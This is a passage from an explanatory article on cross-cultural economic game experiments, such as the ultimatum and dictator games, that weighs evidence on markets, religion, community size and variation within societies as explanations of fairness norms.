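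| Achuar | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
| Quichua | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |

The formula predicts the same offer for the Achuar and the Quichua, but their actual offers were 18 points apart, more than half the range across the whole study.

Henrich and colleagues also asked whether market integration and cooperation raise offers by making refusals more likely. When they added each group's income-maximising offer to the regression, it had only a small, insignificant effect, and the weights on market integration and cooperation remained large. This suggests that proposers in market societies did not offer more simply because responders were stricter. But they could estimate the income-maximising offer for only nine groups, too few to separate the three influences.

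### How much weight the regression can bear

The regression had only 17 data points, even counting Sangu farmers and herders separately and splitting the Shona into two groups. With so few points, one unusual society can change the result. Rerunning the regression on the published ranks and mean offers again gives an adjusted R² of 47%. Without Lamalera, it falls to about 26%, and neither payoffs to cooperation nor market integration is significant at the 5% level. Without Lamalera and the Aché, the weight on payoffs to cooperation falls by half, and its margin of error is about twice its size. The weight on market integration stays close to 1 throughout.

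The cooperation result may still be right. Few societies in the sample depend heavily on cooperation beyond the family, and Lamalera is the kind of place where the hypothesis predicts high offers, so leaving it out discards real evidence. But the evidence that cooperation matters depends on Lamalera and the Aché, and both sites used unusual procedures. The game was played with cigarettes in Lamalera and compared to sharing meat among the Aché.

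The rankings are subjective. The fieldworkers ranked the societies before the data analysis, but they had presumably seen how people in their own society played, and a researcher who remembered generous offers might have ranked that society a little higher. Henrich and colleagues checked for this bias in the ranking of political complexity, which Henrich did knowing the results and Allen Johnson, an outside expert, did without knowing them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.9. The researchers also swapped each pair of societies that were adjacent in the ranking, one pair at a time, which hardly changed the weights. This shows that small ranking mistakes would not matter, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affected the whole ranking.

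The regression also explains variation in group averages. Differences between groups accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so the two measures account for roughly 6% of it. Knowing how market-oriented a proposer's society was would only slightly improve a guess at the proposer's offer.

The regression also cannot show whether trade teaches people to be fair, fair-minded people find it easier to trade, or something else, such as a strong state, encourages both. Henrich and colleagues write that they had no way of telling. They would have needed an outside event that brought markets to some societies and not others, and the history of these societies did not provide one. In a commentary published with the paper, Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban call the design a quasi-experiment because nobody can assign people to cultures at random, and they conclude that the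 market result is open to "extremely wide interpretation".

### Traders and non-traders in the same society

Henrich and colleagues found almost no evidence that people who trade more make higher offers than their neighbours, as they should if dealing in markets makes a person fairer. Doing wage work had no significant relationship with ultimatum offers among the Tsimane, Aché, Gnau, Au, Machiguenga or Mapuche. It also had no significant relationship with contributions in four societies that played a public goods game, a common-fund game like the one in Camisea. Among the Orma, however, people who did any wage work made significantly higher ultimatum offers than those who did none.

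Other measures gave mixed results. Machiguenga who grew more crops for sale offered somewhat more, though the evidence was marginal. The amount of land used for cash crops made no significant difference to offers among the Au and the Gnau. Au who planted more land for their own use offered more, the opposite of what the market hypothesis predicts. Tsimane who spoke better Spanish did not offer more once the researchers controlled for village, schooling and trips to town.

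These measures have the same problem as the regression, since people who take paid work may already differ from those who don't. The researchers therefore also used distance from a market, which depends less on a person's character. In the Tsimane area, the town of San Borja is the only source of manufactured goods, medicines and wage work, and Michael Gurven ran the games in five villages at different travel times from it. Offers differed from village to village, but distance from the town didn't predict them. Distance from a market didn't predict offers among the Au and the Gnau either.

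Small samples explain some of these null results. With 30 proposers, as among the Au, a correlation must be above about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance, so researchers would have missed a moderate effect. But a strong effect should have appeared in more than one of seven societies.

The market hypothesis can still hold if markets change the norms of a whole society and not just the people who trade. If a people who trade with outsiders come to agree that strangers should be treated fairly, children would learn this rule whether or not their own parents sell anything, and traders and non-traders would make the same offers. Henrich and colleagues argue something similar: people acquire their preferences by learning from those around them, and frequent trade can accustom a whole society to the idea that strangers will cooperate. This explains the lack of individual effects well, but it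 is less convincing for distance from San Borja. If norms follow trade, villages near the town should have adopted them more than remote ones, unless norms spread through a whole people regardless of distance. A theory that allows for that is hard to test within any one society.

### Purchased calories, world religion and community size

According to Ensminger and Henrich, the first round had only a subjective ranking of market integration and no systematic data on income, wealth or education across the groups. The second round replaced the fieldworkers' ranking with an estimate of how much of each household's food, measured in calories, came from the market. The researchers also collected data on 19 other variables to test alternative explanations.

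The new sample was also a fair test because 12 of its 16 populations were not in the first round. The team added one of these, the Sursurunga, because the earlier results from New Guinea did not fit the market hypothesis, a choice they would not have made if they had only wanted to confirm it.

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (*Science*, 2010) reported that populations that bought more of their food made higher offers in the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games. With seven economic and demographic variables held constant, people who took part in a world religion (Christianity or Islam) also tended to offer more, though not on every measure. Larger communities were more willing to punish unfair offers, both by refusing them in the ultimatum game and by paying to fine the proposer in the third-party game.

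The paper traces all three patterns to one problem, how to get strangers to deal fairly with each other. Kinship and long acquaintance can keep people honest in a camp of 50, where a cheat has to face the same neighbours tomorrow, but they do much less for a buyer and a seller who will never meet again. Societies that developed norms of fair dealing between strangers could trade more widely and grow larger, and their members came to hold these norms as values, not only as good tactics. Religions with many followers may have helped by giving strangers a common set of rules. In a large community, a bad reputation doesn't follow a person everywhere, so people have to be willing to punish those who cheat. Richard McElreath, one of the researchers, contrasted a small town in Kansas, which can rely on everyone knowing everyone else, with New York, which needs punishment.

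Dictator game results partly fit this account. The Hadza and the Tsimane, who get most of their food from the wild or from their own gardens, gave much less than the wage workers in Accra. But the Au and the Sursurunga of New Guinea were still exceptions. They live mainly by gardening, yet they gave about as much as the workers in Accra and more than the Gusii, many of whom have wage jobs.

American students are another exception. Emory students buy almost everything they eat, yet they gave only 32%. George Ainslie, in another commentary on the first round, wrote that generosity increases with market integration and then falls sharply among Western students. Age may explain this fall better than markets do, since the Missouri adults gave much more than the students.

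Buying food is also an imperfect measure of dealing with strangers. A herder who sells a cow once a year and lives on purchased maize would score high, though he might meet few strangers, while a villager who grows her own food but sells baskets to tourists would score low. The measure is more objective than a rank, but it only indirectly reflects whom people trust.

The religion result is harder to interpret because missions often arrive with schools, clinics, roads and shops. The few Machiguenga who offered half may have picked up the idea from missionaries, but we can't tell whether it came from a sermon, a schoolteacher or a missionary's way of paying for work. The study controlled for income and education, which removes some of this confusion but not all of it, because contact with outsiders has many other effects.

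The finding on community size has to be reconciled with an earlier analysis from 2010, in which Marlowe and colleagues found that people in smaller societies were no less ready to refuse ultimatum offers. The two analyses may measure size differently, because a large population can live in small settlements. The villagers of Yasawa rarely refused low offers, as the theory predicts for small communities, but the Hadza, whose camps are smaller still, often did. The evidence for a link with size therefore seems stronger for punishing on behalf of others than for refusing an offer made to oneself, which anger alone can motivate.

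### A village between two economies

If markets change norms, there should be a period when the economy has changed but the norms have not yet adjusted. Barrett and Haley describe a village in such a period in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*. The Shuar traditionally hunted and gardened in the Upper Amazon of Ecuador and Peru, and their households valued independence so highly that families unhappy with their neighbours often left. The village, Chinimpi, had about 300 people and got a road in the early 1990s. By 2002, when the researchers ran the second-round games there, it also had intermittent electricity.

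Chinimpi was only partly in the market economy. Households got less than a quarter of their food from the Sunday markets in the nearest town, and the average household earned about $737 a year. Most people did no wage work, but a small group worked for wages almost all the time. Game and fish had become scarce, and families now grew food on their own land.

The loss of game animals may itself have affected sharing. The Shuar share meat widely, because a hunter's luck varies from day to day, but they usually keep garden food within the family. The ecological explanation is that people learn to share when their food depends on luck, so a village that stops hunting gets less practice. But foraging alone doesn't determine how people play, since the Aché, who foraged until recently, offered far more than the Hadza, who still do.

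Barrett and Haley describe how Shuar villagers in Chinimpi tried to run a new business on an old norm. The World Bank had paid for a small plant to process sugar cane, and the villagers tried to organise a growers' cooperative like a *minga*, the same kind of communal work party as in Conambo. Anyone who missed a *minga* could expect a scolding and a bad reputation. The cooperative collapsed within a year. A *minga* takes a day's work that everyone can see, while a business needs people to plant cane long before anyone earns from it. Poor training also contributed, since the builders left soon after finishing the plant. Barrett and Haley suggest that the Shuar had norms for sharing food and clearing fields but not yet for running a business together.

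About 20 proposers gave 35% as dictators and 37% in the ultimatum game. Dictator offers clustered at 20% and at half. Few responders would refuse any offer, and 14 of 20 would have accepted 0. Third parties were less tolerant, and about half would pay to punish offers of 20% or less.

Unlike most first-round groups, the Shuar showed a link between individual market exposure and giving. Dictators who had worked more days for wages in the past month gave more, with a correlation of 0.61. In the regression, one standard deviation more wage work went with about half a standard deviation more giving, or roughly 10 points. Barrett and Haley call this a 50% increase, but they measured offers in standard deviations too. Wage work made no difference to ultimatum offers.

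That is weak evidence for the market hypothesis. The regression had 21 players, and the researchers added wage work after six other characteristics had explained almost nothing, so one strong result could easily be due to chance. Shuar players' offers in the two games were also only weakly correlated (0.17, compared with 0.51 in Yasawa), which suggests that the dictator game did not measure a stable sense of fairness in each person.

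Comparing the Shuar with their neighbours makes the market explanation look weaker still, because offers across the three groups run in the opposite order to the one it predicts. The Achuar speak a closely related language and share many Shuar customs but have had less contact with markets, and they offered more than the Shuar (43%). The Quichua, who sometimes share villages with both, are known locally as the more experienced traders, and they offered 25%.

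The first-round index was meant to measure involvement in markets. It ranks the Quichua slightly below the Achuar, although Barrett and Haley describe the Quichua as more involved in markets. This may be because the index also includes political complexity, on which the Achuar rank higher because their families form wider alliances.

Norms that lag behind the economy could explain the Shuar results, but they could explain almost any result in a changing village, since low offers could be attributed to old norms and high offers to new ones. A better test would be to repeat the games in Chinimpi after another generation of market life. Comparing Chinimpi with remote Shuar villages could also help separate the effects of religion and markets, because a world religion reached those villages before the market did. Barrett and Haley report that missionaries had already reduced killings there, although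 people still lived much as before and had no road.

### Reputation and institutions

People may begin dealing fairly in markets to protect their reputations. Jean Ensminger suggested this about Orma wage workers, since people who sell labour or goods benefit from being known for fair dealing. Barrett and Haley make a similar argument about Shuar wage workers, who were poorer than their neighbours and had more reason to build good relations with people who might hire or trade with them. The workers may have brought the habit into a game where nobody could reward them for it. Barrett and Haley call this explanation speculative.

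Burnham and Kurzban describe two experiments that give some support to the idea that reputation makes people generous. In one, people contributed 29% more to a public good in the presence of human eyes, and in the other, dictators gave 32% more when they saw a pair of eyespots. People seem to respond to signs of being watched even when, as with a picture, nobody can report what they did. However, the Orma and the Samburu gave just as much when not even the researcher could know what they had given. If reputation explains their generosity, it does so through long habit rather than worry about the game itself.

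Ken Binmore, an economist who commented on the first round, also gives habit a role. He argues that people start an unfamiliar game with whatever norm it brings to mind, a norm that survives because it works in the repeated dealings of everyday life. With enough practice, players adapt to the game's rules. He notes that when students play public goods games repeatedly with new partners, about 90% eventually contribute nothing. Players adapt more slowly in the ultimatum game because any division can be an equilibrium, so a group may stay near its starting point for a long time. On this view, markets matter because they change the everyday dealings that people's norms come from. Nobody in either round played the same game repeatedly, so we don't know how much of the difference between societies would have lasted.

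The reach of a society's institutions may also matter more than how much its people buy and sell. Brian Paciotti and Craig Hadley's *The Ultimatum Game in Southwestern Tanzania* (2003) compares two neighbouring peoples, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe. The Sukuma made more generous offers, which Paciotti and Hadley connect with the wider reach of Sukuma institutions, which organise cooperation and settle disputes across many villages. Such institutions could teach people to deal fairly with strangers even without markets. But the comparison covers only two peoples, who also differ in other ways.

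This explanation and the market one may describe the same change, since long-distance trade needs someone to settle disputes and large institutions make trade safer. The first-round ranks for markets and political complexity have a correlation of 0.91, so a regression on 17 groups could not have separated their effects.

### Later tests of market exposure

In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke tried to separate cause from effect by comparing the folklore of 943 pre-industrial ethnic groups. The folklore of groups that had money and traded with other communities put more emphasis on helping others, on trust, and on moral rules that apply to everyone, not only to one's own people, than the folklore of groups that did not.

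To test whether trade caused the difference, Enke compared neighbouring groups and used two factors that made trade more likely. One was closeness to historical trade routes, and the other was a varied local environment, which gives neighbours different goods to exchange. The link remained, though he describes the evidence as tentative. Trade routes may also bring missionaries, armies and stories, so their effect need not come from trade. In addition, people who tell stories about generosity may not divide money equally.

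*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) reports experiments with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where neighbours differ sharply in how much they take part in the market. Comparing people within the same village rules out differences in climate, local history and village customs, though people still choose how to make a living. The experiments tested whether participants would break a rule, so they measured honesty more than generosity. People who took part in the market behaved more morally towards anonymous others. They also treated fellow villagers and outsiders alike, while those who did not take part behaved better towards people from their own village.

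If markets mainly lead people to show strangers the consideration they already show neighbours, markets should affect offers most when a player's partner is an outsider. In the second round's ultimatum and dictator games, however, players knew that their unnamed partner came from their own community. The offers are therefore a weak test of the 2010 paper's central claim that markets teach people to be fair to strangers.

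## How much do people within one society differ?

In the first round, differences between groups accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Payoffs to cooperation and market integration explained 47% of the variation between group means. These percentages don't conflict, because they are shares of different totals.

### Why 12% and 47% are compatible

The variance of a set of offers is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The total variance is the variance between groups plus the variance within them.

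Suppose, for illustration, that all the offers together have a standard deviation of 0.16 of the stake. Groups account for 12% of the variance, so the standard deviation would be about 0.055 between groups and 0.15 within them. Cooperation and markets explain 47% of the variance between groups, which is less than 6% of the total variance.

If offers follow a bell curve with these numbers, two people from the same group differ by 17 points on average and two people from different groups by 18. The first-round means were more spread out than this, which would widen the gap between those two averages somewhat.

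Some of the variation within a group comes from the same person giving different amounts on different occasions, rather than from lasting differences between people. When Tsimane villagers in Bolivia played two versions of the dictator game on the same day, the correlation between villagers' two offers was between 0.42 and 0.61 in seven villages and not significant in the other two.

Members of a group can also share a norm without all following it. In Yasawa, fewer than half of the proposers offered the share that nearly everyone called proper. So we can't infer from the spread of offers how much people agree about what is fair.

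### One people, sixteen villages

If a researcher estimates each society's average from one village, any difference between two villages will look like a difference between two societies. Lamba and Mace (2011) criticized the earlier field experiments for this in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*. To test the criticism, they compared 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India.

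The villagers played a public goods game with money. Lamba and Mace also measured how people shared salt, an essential food, because this is closer to an everyday decision. About 4% of the variation in money contributions was between villages, which Lamba and Mace considered roughly comparable to the 12% between the first-round societies.

Money contributions were related to a player's age and to the number of people the player had invited to a festival, which Lamba and Mace used to measure social network size. Behaviour with salt was instead related to a person's number of adult sisters and to village size, with less cooperation in larger villages. Lamba and Mace concluded that local conditions such as these, not cultural differences, drive the variation between communities.

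### The reply

In *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) disputed both the criticism and the comparison. The criticism that they had mostly sampled single communities was wrong, because eight of the 15 first-round sites and 11 of the 16 second-round sites included more than one. In a longer online version of the letter, they count 58 communities in the first round, but 28 of these were Shona villages in Zimbabwe, so the other 14 sites had only 30 between them.

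They also divided the variation in the second round into three parts. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the other two from 100%:

| Measure | Between societies | Between communities in the same society | Within communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator offer | 10.5% | 4.5% | 85.0% |
| Ultimatum offer | 23.5% | 3.0% | 73.5% |
| Offer in the third-party punishment game | 10.0% | 4.3% | 85.7% |
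| Minimum acceptable offer | 29.5% | 1.8% | 68.7% |
| Lowest offer that third parties leave unpunished | 37.9% | 2.8% | 59.3% |

Societies differed more than communities did on every measure. Variation between societies was about twice as large as variation between communities for dictator offers, and about 16 times as large for minimum acceptable offers. People in the same society therefore seem to agree more about which offers to refuse or punish than about how much to give.

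The figures probably overstate the importance of societies somewhat. Most sites had their own researcher and translator, so any effect of the researcher or translator would count as a difference between societies. Five sites had only one community, so differences between communities could not show up there.

Lamba and Mace's 4% and the earlier 12% also have different denominators. The 4% is a share of the variation among the Pahari Korwa alone, while the 12% is a share of the variation across all the first-round societies. A fairer comparison leaves out the differences between societies in the table. Communities then account for 3.0 out of 76.5, or about 4%, of the variation in ultimatum offers, and about 5% of the variation in dictator offers. The Pahari Korwa villages therefore differed from one another about as much as villages within the same second-round society did. These differences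 are real, but a study of one people can't show how much peoples differ from each other.

Henrich and colleagues also objected to comparing a public goods game with an ultimatum game. Among the Tsimane, 27% of the variation in public goods contributions was between villages, compared with 13% for ultimatum offers. They inferred that using a public goods game would have doubled their own 12%, making it six times Lamba and Mace's figure. Data from one people are weak evidence for this inference. The Tsimane figures also partly support Lamba and Mace, because differences between Tsimane villages accounted for about as large a share of the variation in ultimatum offers as differences between the 15 societies did in the first round.

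The two sides also disagreed about what a cultural explanation predicts. Henrich and colleagues argue that people who share a norm can still behave differently because their circumstances also influence their decisions. Norms can also change in response to local conditions, so behaviour can be related to those conditions even when people learned it from each other. And a game may not remind people of any norm, in which case age, family ties and other factors can have more influence. On this view, the Pahari Korwa may have had no strong norm about common funds of money.

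All of this is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with offers alone, because similar offers would be evidence of a norm, while varied offers could mean that the game had not brought one to mind. Lamba and Mace replied in the same journal that researchers need to measure variation in behaviour at several levels. The table above does so for the second round. It supports Henrich and colleagues on the size of the differences between societies, but it can't show whether they come from culture or circumstances.

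### The ultimatum game in 21 villages

Lamba and Mace next ran the ultimatum game itself, which avoided the problem of comparing different games. In *The evolution of fairness* (2013), they define a fairness norm as an equilibrium that people learn from their culture and in which bargainers have coordinated expectations of each other, which is close to a fairness convention. They reasoned that if the Pahari Korwa as a whole had such a norm, offers should be similar across their villages, and proposers should offer more where responders demand more.

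Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness* reports that Lamba and Mace invited 340 Pahari Korwa people in 21 villages to play the ultimatum game with a stake of 100 rupees, or about two days' pay. The Pahari Korwa seem a good choice for studying differences within one society, because they share a language and way of life while hills or forests separate neighbouring villages. According to The Dish's *What’s Fair Is Fair* (2014), the most common offer was half, but people in some villages offered around 30% and in others as much as 70%. Responders refused only five offers and accepted some as low as 5%.

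Lamba and Mace found neither of the patterns they were looking for. They concluded that people's ideas of a fair division can vary over short distances, and that the variation researchers attribute to cultural norms may come from individuals responding to their local environment.

Some of the range between village averages must be due to chance. If the 340 players formed 170 pairs, each village had only about eight proposers. If individual offers had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points, the highest and lowest averages among 21 villages with the same norm would still typically differ by 20 to 27 points. The reported range is about 40 points, so the villages probably did differ, but by less than the extremes suggest.

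The test of whether offers and refusals go together is weaker, because the five refusals in 21 villages are too few to compare reliably with the offers. The rarity of refusals does suggest that fear of refusal wasn't what kept offers high. But this is evidence only against a convention that depends on the threat of refusal. The Yasawans would fail the same test, although they largely agreed on the proper share.

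The 2013 study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the Pahari Korwa share one rule for dividing money, but less reason to doubt that individual villages have their own rules. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask people what they think is proper and what they expect their neighbours to do.

### Nine Tsimane villages

Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture sometimes matters*, had already asked both questions among the Tsimane. They ran dictator games with 211 proposers in nine villages where nobody had played such games before. The stake was 20 bolivianos, and a day's wage was about 25. Recipients guessed the most common offer in their village and earned 5 bolivianos if they were right. The researchers also asked players which offer would be *ruijsis*, the Tsimane word for appropriate behaviour.

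Everyone then played again, but this time proposers knew that the researchers would announce their names and offers to the whole group afterwards.

These are the averages for each village, as percentages of the stake. The guesses and the views on the proper offer come from recipients:

| Village | Private dictator offer | Guess of the most common private offer | Offer considered proper | Public dictator offer |
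|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem | 28 | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Tacuaral | 35 | 23 | 21 | 35 |
| Campo Bello | 36 | 23 | 43 | 46 |
| San Antonio | 38 | 36 | 35 | 44 |
| Jamanchi | 39 | 27 | not asked | 48 |
| San Miguel | 43 | 32 | 32 | 50 |
| Cedral | 47 | 38 | 46 | 42 |
| La Cruz | 50 | 32 | 33 | 49 |
| Chacal | 51 | 38 | 63 | 54 |

Private offers in the nine Tsimane villages ranged from 28% in Jerusalem to 51% in Chacal. This 23-point range is slightly wider than the 21-point range across the nine second-round societies compared earlier. The villages averaged 41%, the same as the Au and the Sursurunga, whereas the Tsimane in the second round gave 26%, the same as the Hadza. A society's ranking can therefore depend heavily on which of its villages researchers visit.

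Procedure may explain part of the difference. In the nine-village study, the coins lay on a line between the two players. In Cosincho, another Tsimane village, they lay in front of the dictator, and Gurven and colleagues suggest that this made people feel more entitled to keep them. Mean offers in Cosincho fell from 32% in 2000 to 26% in 2002.

The village a proposer lived in explained 10% of the variation in private offers. Personal characteristics such as age, sex, schooling, knowledge of Spanish, crop sales and an urgent need for money explained 7%. Together they explained only 13%. The village differences remained after the researchers controlled for these characteristics. Distance from the market town and village population made no significant difference, but people gave about 7 points less in villages that dealt frequently with loggers.

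Residents had some idea of how their neighbours would play. In six of the nine villages, their guesses matched offers in their own village better than offers in most of the other villages. But in eight villages they underestimated the offers, and the average guess was 7 points below the average offer. In the table, the correlation between the average guess and the average private offer is about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance with only nine villages.

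Villages differed more in what people called proper than in what they gave. The average proper offer ranged from 21% in Tacuaral, where only 13 people answered, to 63% in Chacal. Differences between villages accounted for 21% of the variation in these answers, twice their share for actual offers, but most of the disagreement was still within villages. People who thought a larger offer was proper tended to give more. Controlling for this did not remove the differences in offers between villages, so those differences can't be due only to different opinions about fairness.

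Gurven and colleagues expected a strong shared norm to make public offers more uniform, since people would be reluctant to break it openly. The average offer rose slightly, to 45%, and fewer pairs of villages differed significantly (8 of 36, down from 14). But offers varied as much as they had in private.

Gurven and colleagues therefore speculate that the differences reflect passing "moods" more than stable norms. They suggest that meetings, drinking parties and football matches may put a village in a generous mood, while other events may leave it resentful. Their one small piece of evidence is that offers in Cosincho in 2002 were not significantly related to those made there two years earlier.

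Gurven and colleagues present mood as a guess, and repeating the games in all nine villages would test it. Each village also played on a single day, so anything unusual about that day would look like a village difference. Evidence from outside the games makes it less likely that the differences were only accidents of this kind. Gurven and colleagues cite a study of actual gifts and help between households in 37 Tsimane communities, in which the village explained 21% of the variation and personal characteristics explained 8%.

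### Larger camps and new villages

The Hadza offered more in larger camps than in smaller ones. In both games, this held when Marlowe controlled for a player's number of siblings and children in the camp, so the pattern doesn't seem to come simply from people giving more where they have more close relatives.

This is the opposite of the Pahari Korwa result, in which people in larger villages cooperated less over salt. The two tests differ too much to contradict each other directly, but they make it hard to believe in a general rule that generosity rises or falls with community size.

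Hadza camps also change membership often, so each one is unlikely to have its own long-standing norm. People may instead give more in a large camp because more neighbours might hear about a stingy offer, or because generous people live together. In a public goods game, Hadza campmates gave similar amounts, and people were more likely to have social ties with others who gave the same amount. This could be because generous people choose each other or because friends influence each other. Stable membership may also matter, since *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* links the stability of camps among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, to how much people return each other's help.

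In 1982 a resettlement programme in Zimbabwe created new Shona villages. In 1999 Abigail Barr ran the ultimatum game with 117 pairs of people across 14 of these villages and six traditional ones nearby. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* analyses her results and reports fairer play in the resettled villages, where people had fewer relatives among their neighbours. The two groups had much the same language and customs, because the traditional villages were in the areas that had supplied most of the settlers.

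If fair play depended mainly on kinship or long acquaintance, we would expect the opposite result. Settlers living among strangers may have had to work harder at getting along. Gurven and colleagues summarise Barr's earlier analysis of a different game, about trusting a partner with money, in which a wish to build a community helped explain how resettled people played. But nobody assigned families to resettlement at random, and those who moved may already have been more cooperative. The two kinds of village also differed in household size, livestock and the share of old people. If resettlement did cause the difference, it did so within 17 years, which is quick for a norm that people are thought to inherit from their ancestors.

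### Which group, if any, has a norm?

No single kind of group accounts for all these results. In Conambo, the Achuar and the Quichua lived in the same community but made very different offers, so the relevant group there was the ethnic group, not the village. Among the Tsimane, villages that shared a language and way of life differed widely. The Au and the Gnau speak different languages but live only 1.5 kilometres apart, and their offers did not differ significantly.

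Differences between societies explain much more of the variation in refusals and punishment than in giving. They accounted for 30% to 38% of the variation in the lowest offers that people would accept or leave unpunished, and differences between communities within a society added less than 3 percentage points. In dictator offers, at least 85% of the variation was among people in the same community.

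A large difference between groups is not enough to show a norm, because members must also expect the behaviour of one another. Yasawa meets this condition, but the Tsimane villages meet it only in part, because neighbours disagreed widely about what was proper and tended to underestimate what others would give. The Pahari Korwa villages may meet it too, but we can't tell from the game results alone.

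A norm may also cover only one kind of division. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition* (2025) examines a rule in the village of Dizhengdang for dividing a harvest between households that farm together. The researchers asked the people in charge of farming what they did, what they thought was right, and what they believed others thought was right. They then ran an ultimatum game framed as dividing a shared harvest, which let them compare play with a norm they had identified independently. Villagers already knew the usual way to split a crop. Most of the experiments in the two rounds instead used a cash windfall from a stranger, and many of the players may have had no rule for dividing that.

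## Do people in industrialised countries share one fairness norm?

Groups of university students in rich countries play much more alike than villages and herding camps do. Their ultimatum offers usually average 40% to 45% of the stake. Industrialised societies may share a norm of nearly equal division, or their students may make similar offers because they face similar odds of refusal.

### Four cities

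In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the same ultimatum game with students in four countries. Differences between the groups could have come from the translation of the instructions, the value of the currency or the person running the session. To check this, the researchers also ran a market game in each country, in which several buyers made offers to one seller. Competition should drive the price up until the seller gets nearly all the gains, and this happened in all four countries. A bad translation or an unusual experimenter should have affected the market results too, so Roth and colleagues looked elsewhere for the cause of the differences in bargaining.

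The market is a useful but imperfect control. A buyer who dislikes a lopsided deal can't prevent it, because a rival will bid more. Competition could therefore hide a small effect of the language or the experimenter that would appear when two people bargain alone.

Offers were highest in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, lower in Tokyo and lowest in Jerusalem. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the last round, the most common offer was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 40% to 45% in Tokyo and 40% in Jerusalem.

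Roth and colleagues found broadly similar refusal rates in the four cities. Responders in the low-offer cities seemed readier to accept a low offer, which suggested that students in each city shared an idea of what offer was reasonable and that this idea differed between cities. If the Jerusalem students had simply been tougher bargainers, their proposers would have offered little and their responders would have refused low offers, so many more deals should have failed there.

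Figures from a single round are less clear. Offers averaged 36% in Jerusalem, where responders refused a third of them, and 44% in Ljubljana, where responders refused 27%. With about 30 pairs in each city, the six-point difference in refusals could easily be due to chance, but the true difference could also be much larger.

Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, explain the same data with preferences instead of expectations. In their model, a player's satisfaction depends on both players' earnings and on uncertainty. They find that responders in all four countries on average put a negative value on the proposer's earnings.

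Suppose a responder feels every unit the proposer keeps as a loss of a quarter of a unit. An offer of 20 out of 100 is then worth 20 − 0.25 × 80 = 0 to him, so he refuses anything lower. If he feels it as a loss of half a unit, his threshold rises to about 33. Thresholds could therefore differ between countries because responders resent the proposer's earnings to different degrees, without any shared idea of a reasonable offer. This doesn't explain why the resentment would differ, but one possible reason is that people are used to different offers.

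Later comparisons did not reproduce the 1991 ranking of countries. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Buchan, Croson and Johnson in which students in Tokyo offered more than students in Pennsylvania, the reverse of the earlier result. Okada and Riedl (1999) found no difference between Vienna and Kyoto in offers or refusals. A study that samples one city per country cannot show whether Pittsburgh differs from Tokyo more than it differs from New York.

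### What the pooled ultimatum games show

Pooling many experiments helps with this problem, because some countries then have results from several places. The 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected came from 25 countries, including some of the small-scale societies of the first round. These are their averages for the richer countries:

| Country or region | Number of results | Mean offer | Mean refusal rate |
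|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3 | 45% | 19% |
| Western United States | 6 | 43% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 2 | 42% | 9% |
| Israel | 5 | 42% | 18% |
| Eastern United States | 22 | 41% | 17% |
| France | 3 | 40% | 31% |
| Austria | 1 | 39% | 16% |
| Germany | 1 | 37% | 10% |
| Sweden | 1 | 35% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 34% | 23% |
| Spain | 1 | 27% | 29% |

In countries with at least three results, mean offers lie between 40% and 45%. The five Israeli results average slightly more than the 22 from the eastern United States, so the low offers in Jerusalem in 1991 are probably weak evidence about Israelis in general. The outliers come from countries with only one or two results. The mean offer in the Spanish experiment was almost the same as in the Machiguenga village of Camisea, but responders refused 29% of offers in Spain and 5% in Camisea. Groups with similar average offers can therefore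 have very different views of what is acceptable.

Refusal rates vary more than offers. The standard deviation of the mean offer was 6 points across all 75 results, while the standard deviation of the refusal rate was 11 points across the 66 results that included one. Some of this variation comes from the way researchers ran the games. Refusal rates were about 13 points higher in experiments that used the strategy method, after controlling for offer size and other features.

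Oosterbeek and colleagues then grouped the countries into regions, because most had too few results to compare directly. Offers did not differ significantly between regions. Refusal rates were about 13 points higher in Asia than in the eastern United States, but this was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The Asian group combined Japan with Indonesia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, which had an average refusal rate of 34%, so this result is weak evidence about industrialised Asia. The clearest difference was within the United States, where responders in the west refused about 7 points less often than those in the east.

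### Do cultural indices predict the offers?

If national culture shapes fairness, measures of culture should predict how people play. Oosterbeek and colleagues tested this using measures from Geert Hofstede and Ronald Inglehart. Hofstede used surveys of IBM employees to score countries on individualism, which is how far people are expected to look after only themselves and their close family, and power distance, which is how far the less powerful accept unequal power. Inglehart's scale uses the World Values Survey and runs from secular to traditional values, including respect for authority.

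Offers weren't smaller in individualistic countries, and refusals weren't less common where people accept unequal power, though the researchers had predicted both. Trust, approval of competition, income per head and income inequality didn't predict offers or refusals either.

Respect for authority did predict offers. A country that scored one point higher on Inglehart's scale had offers about 1.6 percentage points lower. The United States scored 1.1 and Sweden scored −1.35, so Swedish offers should have been nearly 4 percentage points higher than American ones. But the only Swedish result was 5 percentage points below the average for the eastern United States.

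This result may well be due to chance. The researchers tested seven national measures against both offers and refusals, for a total of 14 tests. If none of the measures mattered and the tests were independent, at least one test would still come out significant at the 5% level about half the time. The researchers also had authority scores for only 13 of the 25 countries and gave the others the average score.

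Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found that individualism does predict behaviour in three other tasks, the dictator game, a tax evasion game and a set of choices between gambles, after controlling for economic development and cultural diversity within countries. This need not contradict the ultimatum result, since a dictator can act on her own values, while a proposer must also consider what the responder will accept. But a country's individualism score is related to its history, wealth and institutions, and statistical controls remove only part of their influence.

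### When nobody can refuse

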